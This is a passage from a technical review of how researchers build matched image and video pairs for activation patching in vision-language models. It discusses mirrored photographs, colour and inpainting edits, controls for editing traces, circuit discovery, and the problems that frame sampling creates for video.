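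Song and colleagues also patched in the other direction and averaged the results over all layers. Copying all the image tokens changed the answer in 63% of cases for LLaVA-1.6, 69% for InternVL3.5 and 51% for Pixtral. Copying the objects with their strips changed it in 34%, 12% and 5% of cases, respectively. Both sets of averages cover the same layers, including late ones where image tokens have little influence. The strips thus carry some of the information about position, as Cui and colleagues found, but in InternVL3.5 and Pixtral, copying them with the objects changes the answer far less often than copying the whole image.

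Activations at the words of the question also carry information about position. In one example in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), two images show objects in the same places with their colours exchanged. Swapping the activations at the word "backpack" served as a control and had no effect, since the backpack hadn't moved. Swapping those at the colour words changed how strongly the model favoured each answer, because each colour was now in a different place.

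### Changing one bar in a chart

Bar charts make a richer test, because the model has to combine several parts of the image to answer. Niu and colleagues generated 500 charts and asked for the value of every bar, which gave 5,932 questions. Series and category names were made-up words such as "Beha", so the model couldn't answer from prior knowledge of the subject. They changed one bar by one tick, worth 5 or 10 units, and kept the other bars, colours, labels and axis the same.

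Because the bars did not line up with the token grid, the researchers copied every token that overlapped a region. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they also tried expanding this selection to 3 by 3 blocks of tokens. They used the same 500 pairs for the changed and unchanged parts of the bar. Both models answered correctly on both charts in every pair.

| Model and selection rule | Recovery, changed part | Recovery, unchanged part | Average tokens, changed / unchanged |
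|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, any overlap | 0.78 | 0.33 | 22 / 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 3 by 3 blocks | 0.91 | 0.42 | 47 / 98 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, any overlap | 0.94 | 0.49 | 5 / 11 |

The changed part restored more of the gap than the unchanged part, even though it contained fewer than half as many tokens. When Niu and colleagues kept only examples in which the changed part had no more tokens than the unchanged part, the difference was nearly the same (0.45 instead of 0.46 for Qwen with any overlap), so patch size does not explain it. They also edited parts of the charts that were irrelevant to the question, such as a different bar. In over 99% of these pairs, the edit did not change whether the model answered correctly.

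They then tested how two changes combine, using sets of four charts that paired two bar heights with two axis scales. Suppose a bar shows 20 on an axis with ticks every 5. Raising the bar by one tick gives 25, doubling the numbers on the axis without moving the bar gives 40, and making both changes gives 50. The changes add 5 and 20 separately but 30 together, so the right answer includes some interaction between them. A model that only added the two separate effects would get 45.

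Niu and colleagues copied the bar's tokens from the chart with the taller bar and the axis tokens from the chart with the doubled scale, and inserted both into the model's run on the original chart. Of the four possible answers, the one reflecting both changes scored highest in 99.6% of 500 sets for InternVL and 90.8% for Qwen. When both groups of tokens came from a single chart with both changes, the figure was 99.6% for both models. Qwen did worse with two source charts, probably because its tokens also carried information about the rest of the chart they came from.

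All of these charts had the same layout, with vertical bars and whole-number values. Niu and colleagues did not test on real charts, which may have truncated axes, annotations or irregular styling. But software draws real charts too, so they probably differ less from the synthetic ones than photographs do from black squares.

### Do the results hold for photographs?

Huang and Chang did not test on natural images. Their model learned to count from 750 training drawings of two black shapes, and this training may have created the mechanism they found. Aligning the shapes with the grid of image patches is another limitation, because the model never has to join parts of an object that only partly fill their patches.

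Che and colleagues studied models not trained on such drawings. They made 100 pairs of images with different numbers of black dots, reusing the program's random seed to preserve the layout. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, copying all the image tokens at layers up to about 15 often changed the model's answer to the source image's count. After that, copying the last token of the prompt had more effect, peaking at layer 23. This resembles the role of the CLS token in the late layers of Huang and Chang's model. But because Che and colleagues copied all the image tokens together, they didn't test whether copying a single dot shared by both images would change the count.

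The closest evidence on that is the partial recovery from patching the unchanged part of a bar. It suggests that tokens in models trained on ordinary data also carry information about their surroundings, though the layers where Huang and Chang saw this may be specific to their model.

Models sometimes count less accurately in simple drawings than in photorealistic images. LLaVA-1.5-7B counted black dots correctly 24% of the time, compared with 54% for objects in photorealistic generated images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73% on the dots and 89% on the objects, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better on the dots. Even so, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on simple synthetic images and improved its results on other counting benchmarks by an average of 8.36%.

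Cui and colleagues tested their findings on increasingly natural images. The strips still mattered when they put the drawn objects on 15 real backgrounds, and when they joined photographs of objects into scenes with three objects in a row. They didn't use activation patching on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, because they say unmodified natural images can't currently supply pairs that differ in exactly one factor. Instead, they used probes to find activation directions that encode position, and strengthened those directions in every image token. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4b's mistakes and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions.

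Those figures use the best strength for each photograph, chosen after seeing the results. When Cui and colleagues chose the strength on some of the mistakes and tested it on others, the intervention corrected 15 of 62 mistakes for Gemma and 18 of 52 for Qwen. Random directions corrected 7 and 9, respectively. The advantage remains but is smaller, and it rests on few examples. This shows that strengthening position information helps, but not that these models handle it in photographs exactly as they do in drawings.

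Song and colleagues also found some transfer to photographs. They used drawn scenes to estimate a direction that distinguishes the object a question is about from the reference object. Strengthening this direction raised accuracy on photographs of household objects from 82.2% to 84.0% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 83.5% to 85.0% for Pixtral. InternVL3.5 was already at 97% and hardly changed.

Salazar and colleagues compared drawings and photographs most directly, by copying the question's tokens within pairs of drawings and within pairs of photographs. For questions about where one object was relative to another, the answer followed the copied tokens in 98% of drawn pairs and 91% of pairs made of a photograph and its mirror image. For questions about where a single object was in the picture, the answer followed them in none of 200 drawn pairs but in 90% of 1,770 photograph pairs. The researchers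 suggest that the model may first have to find the object in a photograph that contains other things, which isn't necessary in a drawing of a single shape.

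## Altering or matching real photographs

Pairs are harder to build from photographs than from drawings, because the researcher didn't choose where each object sits or what surrounds it. A researcher can mirror a photograph, recolour an object in it, find a second photograph with a matching description, or use a generative model to repaint one region.

### Mirroring a photograph

If a dog is to the left of a cat, it is to the right of the cat in the mirror image, and both versions usually look like ordinary photographs. Salazar and colleagues used this to make pairs from seven datasets, five with questions about the relative position of two objects and two with questions about the position of one object in the picture. They used only images for which the correct answer was "left" or "right", asked the same question about each image and its mirrored copy, and reversed the correct answer for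 the copy.

They then dropped every pair in which the model got either version wrong. For Qwen3-VL-4B, this left 959 of 990 two-object pairs and 1,770 of 1,908 single-object pairs. The model is good at telling left from right, so few pairs failed. It scored only 56% across all the single-object questions about photographs, including those with answers such as "top" and "bottom", so the results cover the part of the task that it does best.

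The earlier comparison with drawings used these pairs, and the answer usually followed the question's tokens. Copying one group of tokens at a single layer shows how the information reaches the question's tokens. In the early layers, copying all the image tokens switched the answer to the other side. In the middle layers, copying the question's tokens began to have this effect, and copying the image tokens soon stopped making any difference. InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the same general pattern with lower recovery. When the question's tokens were copied at every layer in Qwen3-VL, the answer followed them in about 99% of two-object pairs for both the 8B and 32B versions, and in 85% (8B) and 94% (32B) of single-object pairs.

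The question is identical in both runs, so its tokens correspond exactly, but the image tokens don't. In a grid 14 tokens wide, mirroring the image moves an object in column 3 to column 12, and vice versa. Copying a vector to the same position would therefore overwrite one part of the scene with another. Copying it to the mirrored position wouldn't fully solve this, because the pixels inside each image patch are also reversed and the vector still carries the positional encoding of its old place. Salazar and colleagues avoided the problem by copying all the image tokens together, so they didn't learn which of them held the answer.

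Mirroring also reverses everything else in the photograph, so the dog faces the other way, the light comes from the opposite side and any writing runs backwards. In a two-object question, it always changes both the order of the objects and each object's coordinates, which Cui and colleagues could separate by shifting a drawn row sideways. The method is also limited to left and right, since turning a photograph upside down to test "above" and "below" would make it look unlike most training images.

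### Changing an object's colour

A colour edit leaves every object in place, so the image tokens stay aligned. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, a dataset of such pairs. They listed objects with a well-known colour, such as strawberries, and searched the web for photographs of each on a white background. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score the photographs for realism and for showing the right object in the right colour, and kept the best one for each object.

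They used the vision-language model LLaVA-Next to estimate how likely the object was to be each common colour, then chose the new colour from the five least likely. They avoided close pairs such as red and orange. They then outlined the object with a segmentation model and changed the hue inside the outline, preserving texture and shading. This produced 575 colour pairs. Another 877 pairs reverse the usual sizes of two objects so that, for example, a fly is bigger than a strawberry.

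When Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three models for the colour of "this" object, the models were correct on 82% to 84% of the altered images and 82% to 87% of the originals, so the edit usually changes the answer. In most mistakes on the altered images, the models confused similar shades, such as gold and orange. Lietzow and colleagues instead keep the altered image and change the question.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* used 100 of the colour pairs for patching in each of nine models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The altered image (a blue banana, for example) was the target and the usual one (a yellow banana) was the source. The researchers first converted the last token's vector at different depths directly into word scores, to find where "blue" overtakes "yellow". They then patched a layer chosen from this analysis and counted how often the answer switched from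 the altered colour to the usual one.

| Tokens copied | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

The first row is the least informative, because copying every token at a layer should reproduce the model's answer for the yellow banana. Among examples where the model had originally named the altered colour, 79% to 94% switched. The researchers suggest that redundancy between layers explains some of the failures, but replacing every token leaves no unpatched route for information about the altered colour. It is more likely that the model didn't give the expected answer for the ordinary photograph either.

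They also found no switches in the opposite direction in 900 patched runs, and take this to confirm that the layer's effect works in only one direction. But the source always showed the usual colour, so the patch could not have supplied an altered colour. Swapping source and target would test whether the effect also works in the opposite direction.

In seven of the nine models, copying only the image tokens had almost the same effect as copying everything. The exceptions were Qwen2-VL-7B, with 57 switches instead of 82, and InternVL2-8B, with 51 instead of 63. Most of the colour information was therefore still in the image tokens at the patched layer. This may also explain why copying the last token did so little, because later layers can still bring colour from the image tokens to the last token, much as Huang and Chang proposed for the CLS token in their counting model. The result doesn't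 rule out a larger role for the last token in later layers.

A blue banana differs from a yellow one in how unusual it is, as well as in colour. If some components respond to anything unexpected, patching them could change the answer even if they carry no information about blue or yellow. A pair with two common colours, such as a red and a green apple, would avoid this, but it would also remove the conflict between the image and the model's learned knowledge that these studies were meant to examine.

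The same concern applies to another measurement in *Arbitration Failure*. The paper compares the activations for the altered and usual images and finds that they were about as far apart when the model wrongly gave the usual colour as when it answered correctly. It concludes that the model registered the altered colour but failed to use it. However, the distance reflects every difference between the two images. Probes trained to address this could read the colour from early layers, but the paper acknowledges that more specific probes would be needed to separate colour from features correlated with it.

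### Pairing two separate photographs

Instead of editing anything, a researcher can look for two photographs whose labels differ in one respect. This was the main idea of NOTICE, the 2024 method whose results Golovanevsky and colleagues compared with those from Gaussian noise. They drew the pairs from three existing datasets:

- SVO-Probes has over 48,000 image-caption pairs labelled with a subject, a verb and an object. One pair of photographs shows a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass.
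- MIT-States has about 53,000 photographs labelled with a thing and its state, so a modern building can be paired with an ancient one.
- FER-2013 has 35,887 small greyscale photographs of faces labelled with one of seven emotions. Golovanevsky and colleagues grouped these into positive, negative and neutral and chose the alternative from a different group.

Each question offered two answers, such as "happy or angry". The models had to produce the right one exactly, including its grammatical form, and often didn't. BLIP scored 16% on SVO-Probes, 45% on MIT-States and 66% on faces, while LLaVA scored 41%, 68% and 79%. Golovanevsky and colleagues patched 500 examples per task that BLIP had answered correctly, with the right option listed first in half of them. The findings about BLIP on SVO-Probes therefore come from the minority of questions it could answer.

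Image tokens in two separate photographs don't necessarily correspond, so the researchers patched at words in the prompt, which were the same in both runs. In BLIP, they copied activations at the correct answer, such as "puppy". In LLaVA, patching individual attention heads at the correct answer had little effect, changing the logit difference by an average of at most 0.016. Patching at "Assistant:", the last part of the prompt, changed it by up to 0.4.

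The researchers called a head universal if its effect was at least two standard deviations above average across tasks. In BLIP, three of the heads that connect words to the image were universal. One, in layer 3, mattered both when they changed the image and when they changed the text. It attended to the part of the image that matched the word, and for emotions it attended to the mouth. Another, in layer 5, mattered when they changed the image, and usually attended away from the named object. The third mattered only when they changed the text. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for both kinds of change mostly reduced attention to a few uninformative image patches that otherwise received a lot of it.

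Patching shows that these heads affect the answer, but the evidence for their roles comes from inspecting attention maps. Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge that such maps can give a plausible but incorrect explanation of a prediction.

The labels control very little of a photograph's content. The puppy and the goat may differ in size, pose, lighting, distance from the camera and the kind of grass they lie on. The faces vary less, since they are all small greyscale crops, but they belong to different people. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that such differences are acceptable because image encoders recognise objects against many backgrounds. But a model's activations can differ between two backgrounds even when its answer is the same, and patching copies those differences too.

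Averaging over many pairs should largely cancel differences that vary at random, but not those that consistently accompany one animal. If goats usually appear in fields and puppies in gardens, any component that responds to fields would seem to help identify goats.

These extra differences matter less when a patch has no effect. In their object-naming test, Salazar and colleagues paired photographs that shared a question, such as "What is the person holding?", and copying the question's tokens almost never changed the answer. Any of the many differences between the two photographs could have given the patch an effect, so this result is stronger evidence than it would be from a closely matched pair.

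### Repainting one region

A generative model can combine some advantages of editing and matching. It can turn the puppy into a goat and leave the same grass around it. The researcher supplies a mask, which marks the pixels that may change, and a short description of what should appear there.

Researchers have used such edits for patching since at least NOTICE, in which Golovanevsky and colleagues ran a side experiment using the image generator Stable Diffusion to change the subject, action or object in photographs from SVO-Probes. The patching results closely resembled those from pairs of separate photographs. Some of the edited images did not match the request or had faults such as extra fingers. The edits worked better when the labels were simple words, such as "grass" instead of "meadow".

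Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, made masked edits their main method. They object that NOTICE's pairs can also differ in the background or the main object. They took questions from GQA, a large set of questions about photographs, and had GPT-4o propose a change to an object, a property or a relationship, such as "red" to "green". They located the relevant region with a labelled or detected box, traced its outline with a segmentation model, and repainted only that region. They checked the results by eye and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or spread outside the region.

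They then ran LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B on the edited image and restored the original's activations at the affected tokens, one layer at a time. Objects mattered most in early layers (about 5 to 10), and properties and relationships somewhat later (about 9 to 15). In a separate test, they masked individual attention heads on the original images to find which ones helped or hurt the answer. Scaling up the helpful heads and scaling down the harmful ones improved accuracy on three benchmarks.

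Two choices by Wang and colleagues make their patching results less specific than their edits. They kept an example if the model answered correctly on the original image and incorrectly on the edited one, whatever the incorrect answer was. An edit meant to turn a car green would pass this test even if the result no longer looked like a car. They also measured only the logit of the original answer, which can rise without the new answer's logit falling. Keeping only examples where the model gave the new answer, and measuring the difference between the two logits, would tie the result more closely to the intended change.

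Research on visual explanations has developed more formal ways to keep edits local. These methods edit an image until a classifier's output changes, to show what the classifier relies on. *MaskDiME* (2026) shows that two earlier methods spread their changes over the whole image or scattered them. It uses a mask to concentrate changes in the regions that matter to the decision. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* first makes a trial edit to a compressed version of the image and records which parts most affect the classifier. It then blurs this record and removes low values to create a mask, and makes the final edit only inside that mask.

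They tested this on 100 photographs of zebras and sorrel horses. Edits to the compressed version scored 0.74 for similarity to the original without a mask and 0.95 with one. The mask also made the images more realistic on a standard measure, and 99% of the masked edits still changed the classifier's answer. Masked edits made directly to the pixels scored even better on similarity (0.97) and realism, but the researchers found that they contained artefacts, had little recognisable meaning and still altered much of the background. An edit can therefore score high on similarity without being local or meaningful, so it is worth inspecting a map of the changed pixels.

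In a patching experiment, such edits may not isolate one variable that the researcher chose, because the mask marks whatever affects this classifier's output. As with adversarial images, the change is sure to affect the model but may be hard to describe. V-SEAM avoids this problem by taking its mask from the outline of the object in the question.

The table compares the four kinds of pair on the conditions for a clear result.

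| Kind of pair | Differs in one variable | Answer changes | Resembles training images | Tokens correspond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | No, everything changes sides | Yes, for left and right | Usually | Question tokens only |
| Colour edit | Nearly, but the object also becomes unusual | Usually | Less so, if the colour is unnatural | Yes |
| Separate photographs | No, only the labels match | If the model can answer both | Yes | Question tokens only |
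| Masked generative edit | Nearly, if the edit stays local | Needs checking | Depends on the edit | Yes, outside the mask |

### Traces left by editing

Even a well-placed edit can change more than the researcher intended. Suppose a tool repaints a red car green. The new paint may be smoother than the old, its edges too sharp, and a wet road may still reflect red. If the tool compresses and rebuilds the whole image, it may also alter fine texture far from the car. Because these traces appear only in the edited image, restoring activations from the original removes them along with the new colour. A component that responds to smooth texture could therefore score well in an experiment about colour.

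A null edit can reveal effects of the editing process itself. The researcher uses the same tool and mask but asks for what is already there, in this case a red car. Suppose the logit for "red" minus the logit for "green" is +4 on the original, −3 on the green version and +2.5 on the null edit. The green edit creates a gap of 7 points from the original, but the null edit creates a gap of 1.5 without changing the colour. About a fifth of what the patches could recover may therefore come from the editing process.

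The null edit can also replace the original photograph as the source. Both images then contain similar traces, so the remaining gap of 5.5 points better measures the effect of colour. Patching between the original and the null edit shows which components respond to the traces. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals* similarly maps changed pixels by comparing each edited image with a rebuilt version of the original instead of the original.

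The control isn't perfect, since painting red over red may leave fainter traces than painting green over red. With a hue shift, keeping the same hue would leave the pixels unchanged and test nothing, so a small shift to another shade of red would be more useful. A further check is to apply the full edit to an object that the question doesn't mention, as Niu and colleagues did with bars in charts.

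### Removing an object to find a circuit

Masked edits can also remove an object. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used such edits to look for circuits in vision transformers. Their method, Vi-CD, treats each attention head and MLP as a node, and each route from one node's output to a later node as an edge. A circuit is a small set of edges that is enough for the model to recognise a class, such as zebras.

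For each class, they took 128 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly. The contrasting version of each came from ForAug, a dataset in which a segmentation model has cut out the object and a generative model has filled the gap with plausible background. If i is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other edge, the input to a node is the sum over its incoming edges of

i × (output on the photograph) + (1 − i) × (output on the version without the object)

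Vi-CD starts with every edge in the circuit and tests them one by one. It permanently removes an edge if switching that edge to the version without the object barely changes the class score. Testing the edges into each head separately would take too long, so Żukowska and colleagues treat all the heads in a layer as sharing one input, which reduces the number of edges by a factor of roughly the number of heads per layer.

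They kept the background so that the circuit would reflect the object and not its surroundings. An edge that carries only background information has much the same value in both versions, so removing it changes little. This also affects how to interpret circuit size. In an ImageNet classifier, fewer than 10% of the edges gave almost perfect accuracy on the class, but the other edges were still active and supplied the background. If the model recognises boats partly by the water around them, a pair with the same water in both images will leave the edges that carry this information out of the circuit, even though the model uses them.

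At similar accuracy, Vi-CD's circuits were about a tenth the size of those from the best of the faster methods tested, which estimate each edge's effect from gradients. Randomly chosen edges did much worse. High accuracy on zebras shows that a circuit can identify a zebra, but not that it can tell one from a similar animal. To test how well circuits distinguish classes, the researchers merged the circuits for two classes, and the merged circuit could tell the two classes apart without further training.

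Żukowska and colleagues also repeated the search 20 times per class with different photographs. Two circuits for the same class typically had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. If each circuit had 100 edges, they would share between 75 and 89. Overlap increased with the number of photographs, and edges from attention heads were the least stable. They suggest that several partly different circuits can do the same job.

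Another set of pairs used printed words. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can mistake a photograph of another object for an orange if the word "orange" appears on it. Żukowska and colleagues paired photographs with copies that had a word added, and searched for the circuit through which the word influences the model. Traces of editing matter less here because the added pixels are what is being studied.

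They then weakened the word's influence along the circuit's edges. For attacks using one large word, the success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. For attacks using words around the border, accuracy fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%. They chose the strength of the intervention to cut successful attacks by about 90%, so the loss of accuracy is more informative than the drop in attacks. The same intervention on random edges was much less effective against the attacks.

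A test with weapons shows why the comparison with random edges matters. CLIP had to match ordinary photographs with captions, some of which had dangerous words inserted, and it chose these altered captions 11.7% of the time. Weakening the circuits for three kinds of gun reduced this to between 4.9% and 5.7%, but weakening the same number of random edges reduced it to about 9%. Roughly 40% of the improvement therefore came from weakening that many edges, regardless of which ones.

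## Why time makes a matched pair harder to build

A video is a series of images, so every frame has the same difficulties as a photograph. Time adds more, because an edit has to stay consistent from frame to frame, an event affects what happens afterwards, and most models receive only some of the frames.

### More tokens for every change

Many video transformers cut a clip into tubelets, which are blocks of pixels covering one small square over two or more consecutive frames, and turn each tubelet into one token. In *ViViT* (2021), an early video transformer, a clip of T frames of H by W pixels, cut into tubelets t frames long, h pixels high and w pixels wide, gives

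⌊T/t⌋ × ⌊H/h⌋ × ⌊W/w⌋ tokens

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels and tubelets of 2 by 16 by 16, this is 16 × 14 × 14, or 3,136 tokens, compared with 196 for a single image.

A still object that covers 12 image patches occupies 12 × 16 = 192 of these tokens. If the object follows different paths in the source and target, the tokens on both paths differ, up to 384 in total. Half of these show the object only in the source, and the other half show it only in the target.

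Copying only a few of these tokens may have no effect, because video models often hold the same information in many places. In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) zeroed the 313 tokens that contributed most to the label "bowling", about a tenth of the total. In one video, the model's score for that label fell only from 17.0 to 16.7. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues found that masking one group of related tokens at a time had little effect. To rank the groups by importance, they had to mask many at once and average over thousands of random selections. So if patching a small region of a video has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the region doesn't matter.

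### Edits that have to last

An edited object has to look right in every frame. When Wang and colleagues repainted regions of photographs, they discarded about 10% of the results. If a tool failed on 10% of frames independently, only about 3% of 32-frame clips would contain no failures. Video editing tools process frames together, so their errors aren't independent. The tools can also make a colour flicker between frames, which can't happen in a photograph, and a video model may respond to the flicker instead of the colour.

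Removing an object is harder still, because its shadows, reflections and other effects must be removed too. *BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026) tested removal tools on 180 pairs of aligned videos with and without an object. A vision-language model scored how completely each tool removed the object and, separately, its effects. The six best tools averaged between 3.2 and 3.6 for the object, depending on the type of effect in the scene, but only between 2.0 and 2.7 for the effects. Steam was the hardest to remove. The scores correlated fairly well with people's ratings (0.62 for objects and 0.73 for effects).

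Shadows and reflections appear at about the same time as the object, but a collision changes what happens afterwards. If a researcher removes the middle tiles from a video of falling dominoes, the later tiles should stay standing. A tool that only fills in the background leaves them falling with nothing to push them. Motamed, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained *VOID*, a removal tool, to work out such consequences. In their study, 25 people each compared it with six other tools on five real videos. The participants preferred VOID in 65% of comparisons and the next best tool, a commercial editor, in 18%. An automated judge gave VOID 3.7 out of 5 for physical interactions, and no other tool more than 2.6.

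Even with a perfect tool, the researcher has to choose whether the later tiles fall. If they still fall, the video is physically impossible, and the model may react to that. If they stay standing, the two videos differ in the missing tiles and in everything that happens afterwards. Patching can then find the parts of the model that register the tiles' final state, which is visible in a single late frame, instead of the parts that track the chain of events.

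If every token can attend to every frame, the difference also spreads to the model's representations of earlier frames. A collision in frame 20 can change the vectors for frame 1 after the first attention layer, even if the pixels in frame 1 are the same in both videos.

### Motion changes appearance

Some variables can't change alone even in a simple animation. A ball rolling left has to appear in different places from a ball rolling right. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich, 2026) calls this the coupling problem. A model might represent leftward motion, or only a series of positions, such as "ball at x" followed by "ball a little to the left of x". Copying either kind of information from one video to the other could change the model's answer about direction.

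Li and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing a large set of videos instead of matching two. They made 3,000 videos of a white ball on a grey background, each 16 frames long. They chose the ball's starting point at random from an area extending well beyond the edges of the screen, so the ball was equally likely to be at any visible point in every frame, however it moved.

They then looked at features, by which they mean single directions in the model's activations. For each feature, they measured the activation at the ball's token in each frame and its covariance with a property of the motion, such as speed. If a feature depends only on where the ball is now, its average activation across videos is the same number μ in every frame. For a given pattern of motion with speed τ_t in frame t, the expected covariance over T frames is

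(μ/T) × Σ(τ_t − average τ) = 0

because the deviations from an average always sum to zero. A covariance reliably different from zero therefore means that the feature depends on something besides the current picture, which could be other frames or the frame number.

Li and colleagues found such features in all three video models they tested, and none in DINOv2, an image model that processes each frame separately. The test doesn't show which property of the motion a feature represents. Erasing these features gave mixed results on an action-recognition task compared with erasing features tied to single frames, so it is unclear how much the models rely on them. The same balancing could still help in patching, because averaging over pairs in which position is unrelated to direction would reduce the influence of position, which no single pair can do.

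### Shifting a clip by one frame

Two videos can show the same event and still have tokens that don't correspond. A model that uses two-frame tubelets groups the frames of a clip as 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on. If a second clip starts one frame later, the groups become 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on. No tubelet covers the same two frames in both clips, so the tokens differ wherever something moves, which is nearly everywhere if the camera moves.

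Starting two frames later would be less disruptive because each pair of frames would stay together and move to the previous time slot, although its positional encoding would change. A shift moves tokens without changing their contents only if it is a whole number of tubelets. In space, too, shifting the image of a dog's head by 8 pixels on a 16-pixel grid changes the contents of the tokens. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) traces the spatial problem to the positional encoding and to the step that turns image patches into tokens, which samples the image at intervals.

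*ViViT* also describes a simpler design that turns each frame into tokens separately. A one-frame shift then moves every token by exactly one time slot, but the same 32 frames produce 6,272 tokens instead of 3,136.

Some software chooses the starting frame at random, making misalignment more likely. Chereddy fixed the random seed, which makes an experiment repeatable but doesn't ensure that the same moment in two videos falls in the same tubelet.

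### Events that fall between frames

Most models receive only k frames of a long video, spaced L/k apart in a clip of length L. For a 60-second clip and 16 frames, the spacing is 3.75 seconds, so a 2-second event at a random time has a 2/3.75 chance, or about 53%, of including a sampled frame.

| Frames sampled from 60 seconds | Spacing | Chance of catching a 2-second event | Sampled frames during the event |
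|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 seconds | 27% | 0 or 1 |
| 16 | 3.75 seconds | 53% | 0 or 1 |
| 30 | 2 seconds | 100% | 1 |
| 60 | 1 second | 100% | 2 |

If two videos differ only during an event that falls between sampled frames, the model receives identical inputs, so the source and target outputs are the same and recovery is zero divided by zero. One sampled frame may be enough to recognise an action, but seeing a change during the event requires at least two. Tubelets add to the problem because, with 16 sampled frames, a two-frame tubelet joins moments 3.75 seconds apart.

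Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, built videos to test the effect of these gaps. They inserted two short action clips into a longer background video and made a twin with the two actions swapped. The twins contained the same frames of each action in a different order, so the answer to "which came first?" was different. Without changing the number of sampled frames, they then shifted the sampling times so that the model saw either both actions or neither. This is possible only if the coverage ratio

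ρ = (event length × k) / L

is below 1. For the 2-second event in a 60-second clip, ρ is 0.53 at 16 frames, the same as the chance of catching it.

Cao and colleagues tested nine vision-language models on 500 videos, with 16 frames sampled from each. When sampling missed both actions, both twins in a pair produced identical inputs and identical answers. The researchers also gave the models a claim about which action came first. When sampling missed both actions, InternVL3-8B accepted 59% of the claims, whether they were true or false. When sampling caught both, it accepted 77% of true claims and 26% of false ones.

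Even when the sampled frames showed the actions and the user made no claim, four of the nine models gave the right order just 50% to 52% of the time, while the other five scored 73% to 83%. Patching the weaker four on such videos would usually find no difference to restore. Replacing the frames that showed the actions with background brought the five better models down to chance, while replacing the same number of other frames did not. Telling the models the time of each sampled frame improved some scores when the actions were visible, but it couldn't help when the frames missed them.

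A longer video can also make a model miss an event that sampling does catch. When Cao and colleagues doubled both the number of frames and the length of the video, keeping the spacing the same, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy fell from 76% to about 52%, while LLaVA-Video-7B's hardly changed. A researcher therefore needs to check that both the sampled frames and the model's answers differ between the two videos.

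### Following identical objects

A model may need more frames to follow an object than to recognise it. In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and swaps the cups around. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, made synthetic videos of this game and a similar one with cards. Their videos satisfy a continuity condition, which guarantees that the frames contain enough information to follow each object:

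2d < Δ

Here d is the furthest that any object moves between consecutive frames, and Δ is the smallest distance between two objects. Suppose the cups are always at least 10 centimetres apart and move at most 4 centimetres between frames. In the next frame, the cup with the ball is within 4 centimetres of its old position. Every other cup is at least 10 centimetres from the ball's cup, and so at least 6 from that old position. Only one cup can be the right match. If the cups could move 6 centimetres, another cup might be just as close.

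Each swap in these videos lasts 2 seconds, so the model needs at least one frame per second. Sampling 16 frames from a minute of video gives only about one frame every 4 seconds, so a whole swap could take place between two samples. A video with the swap would then give the model exactly the same input as a video without it, although the ball ends up under a different cup.

Current models may fail even when they receive enough frames. With three objects and five swaps, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 30% of the time and Gemini-3-Pro (since superseded) 34%, about the same as guessing (33%). Most models were almost perfect with no swaps but did much worse after one. Liu and Lee fine-tuned Molmo2 to write out the object's path before answering, which raised its accuracy to 91%. Patching that model would be more complicated, because its answer also depends on the text it has just written.

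A model can score higher on real videos without tracking anything. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on an existing set of filmed shell games was 80%, but it fell to 31% when Liu and Lee kept only games with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap. Many of the other videos had transparent or distinctive cups, so a single frame could reveal the answer. A patching pair made from those videos would test recognition instead of tracking.

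### Two carriers of order

The order of events reaches a model through the frames themselves and through the positional encoding, which marks each token's time slot. A researcher can change one and leave the other intact. For example, reversing the frames in the usual way moves the last frame to the first slot, where it receives that slot's positional encoding.

The effect of copying a vector depends on how the model encodes position. *ViViT* adds the positional signal to each token before the first layer, so copying the token also copies its original time. Many vision-language models use RoPE (rotary position embedding), which applies the signal inside attention. If a researcher copies a vector from slot 3 to slot 9 in one of these models, it keeps the content of the third frame, but attention treats it as part of the ninth. In later layers, the vector may also contain information about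 its old position, picked up through attention. This matters because some models rely on the position information in the vector and others on the position applied in attention, as Rahman (2026) found in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* by making the two conflict.

### A robot study limited to the first moment

In some tasks, the model's own actions change what it sees next. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) covers three models that control robot arms: π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. Each combines a vision-language model, which processes camera images and an instruction, with an "action expert", which uses the results to generate movements. The paper investigates what information passes between these two parts, and where.

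They say they patched only the first moment of each task because clean pairs can't be built at any other point. At the start, both objects are visible and the arm is in the same position in both runs. A moment later, an arm reaching for an apple and an arm reaching for a banana are in different places, so the wrist camera shows a different view, and the hand may hide one of the objects. A pair from this stage would differ in all these ways as well as in which object the robot is meant to pick up.

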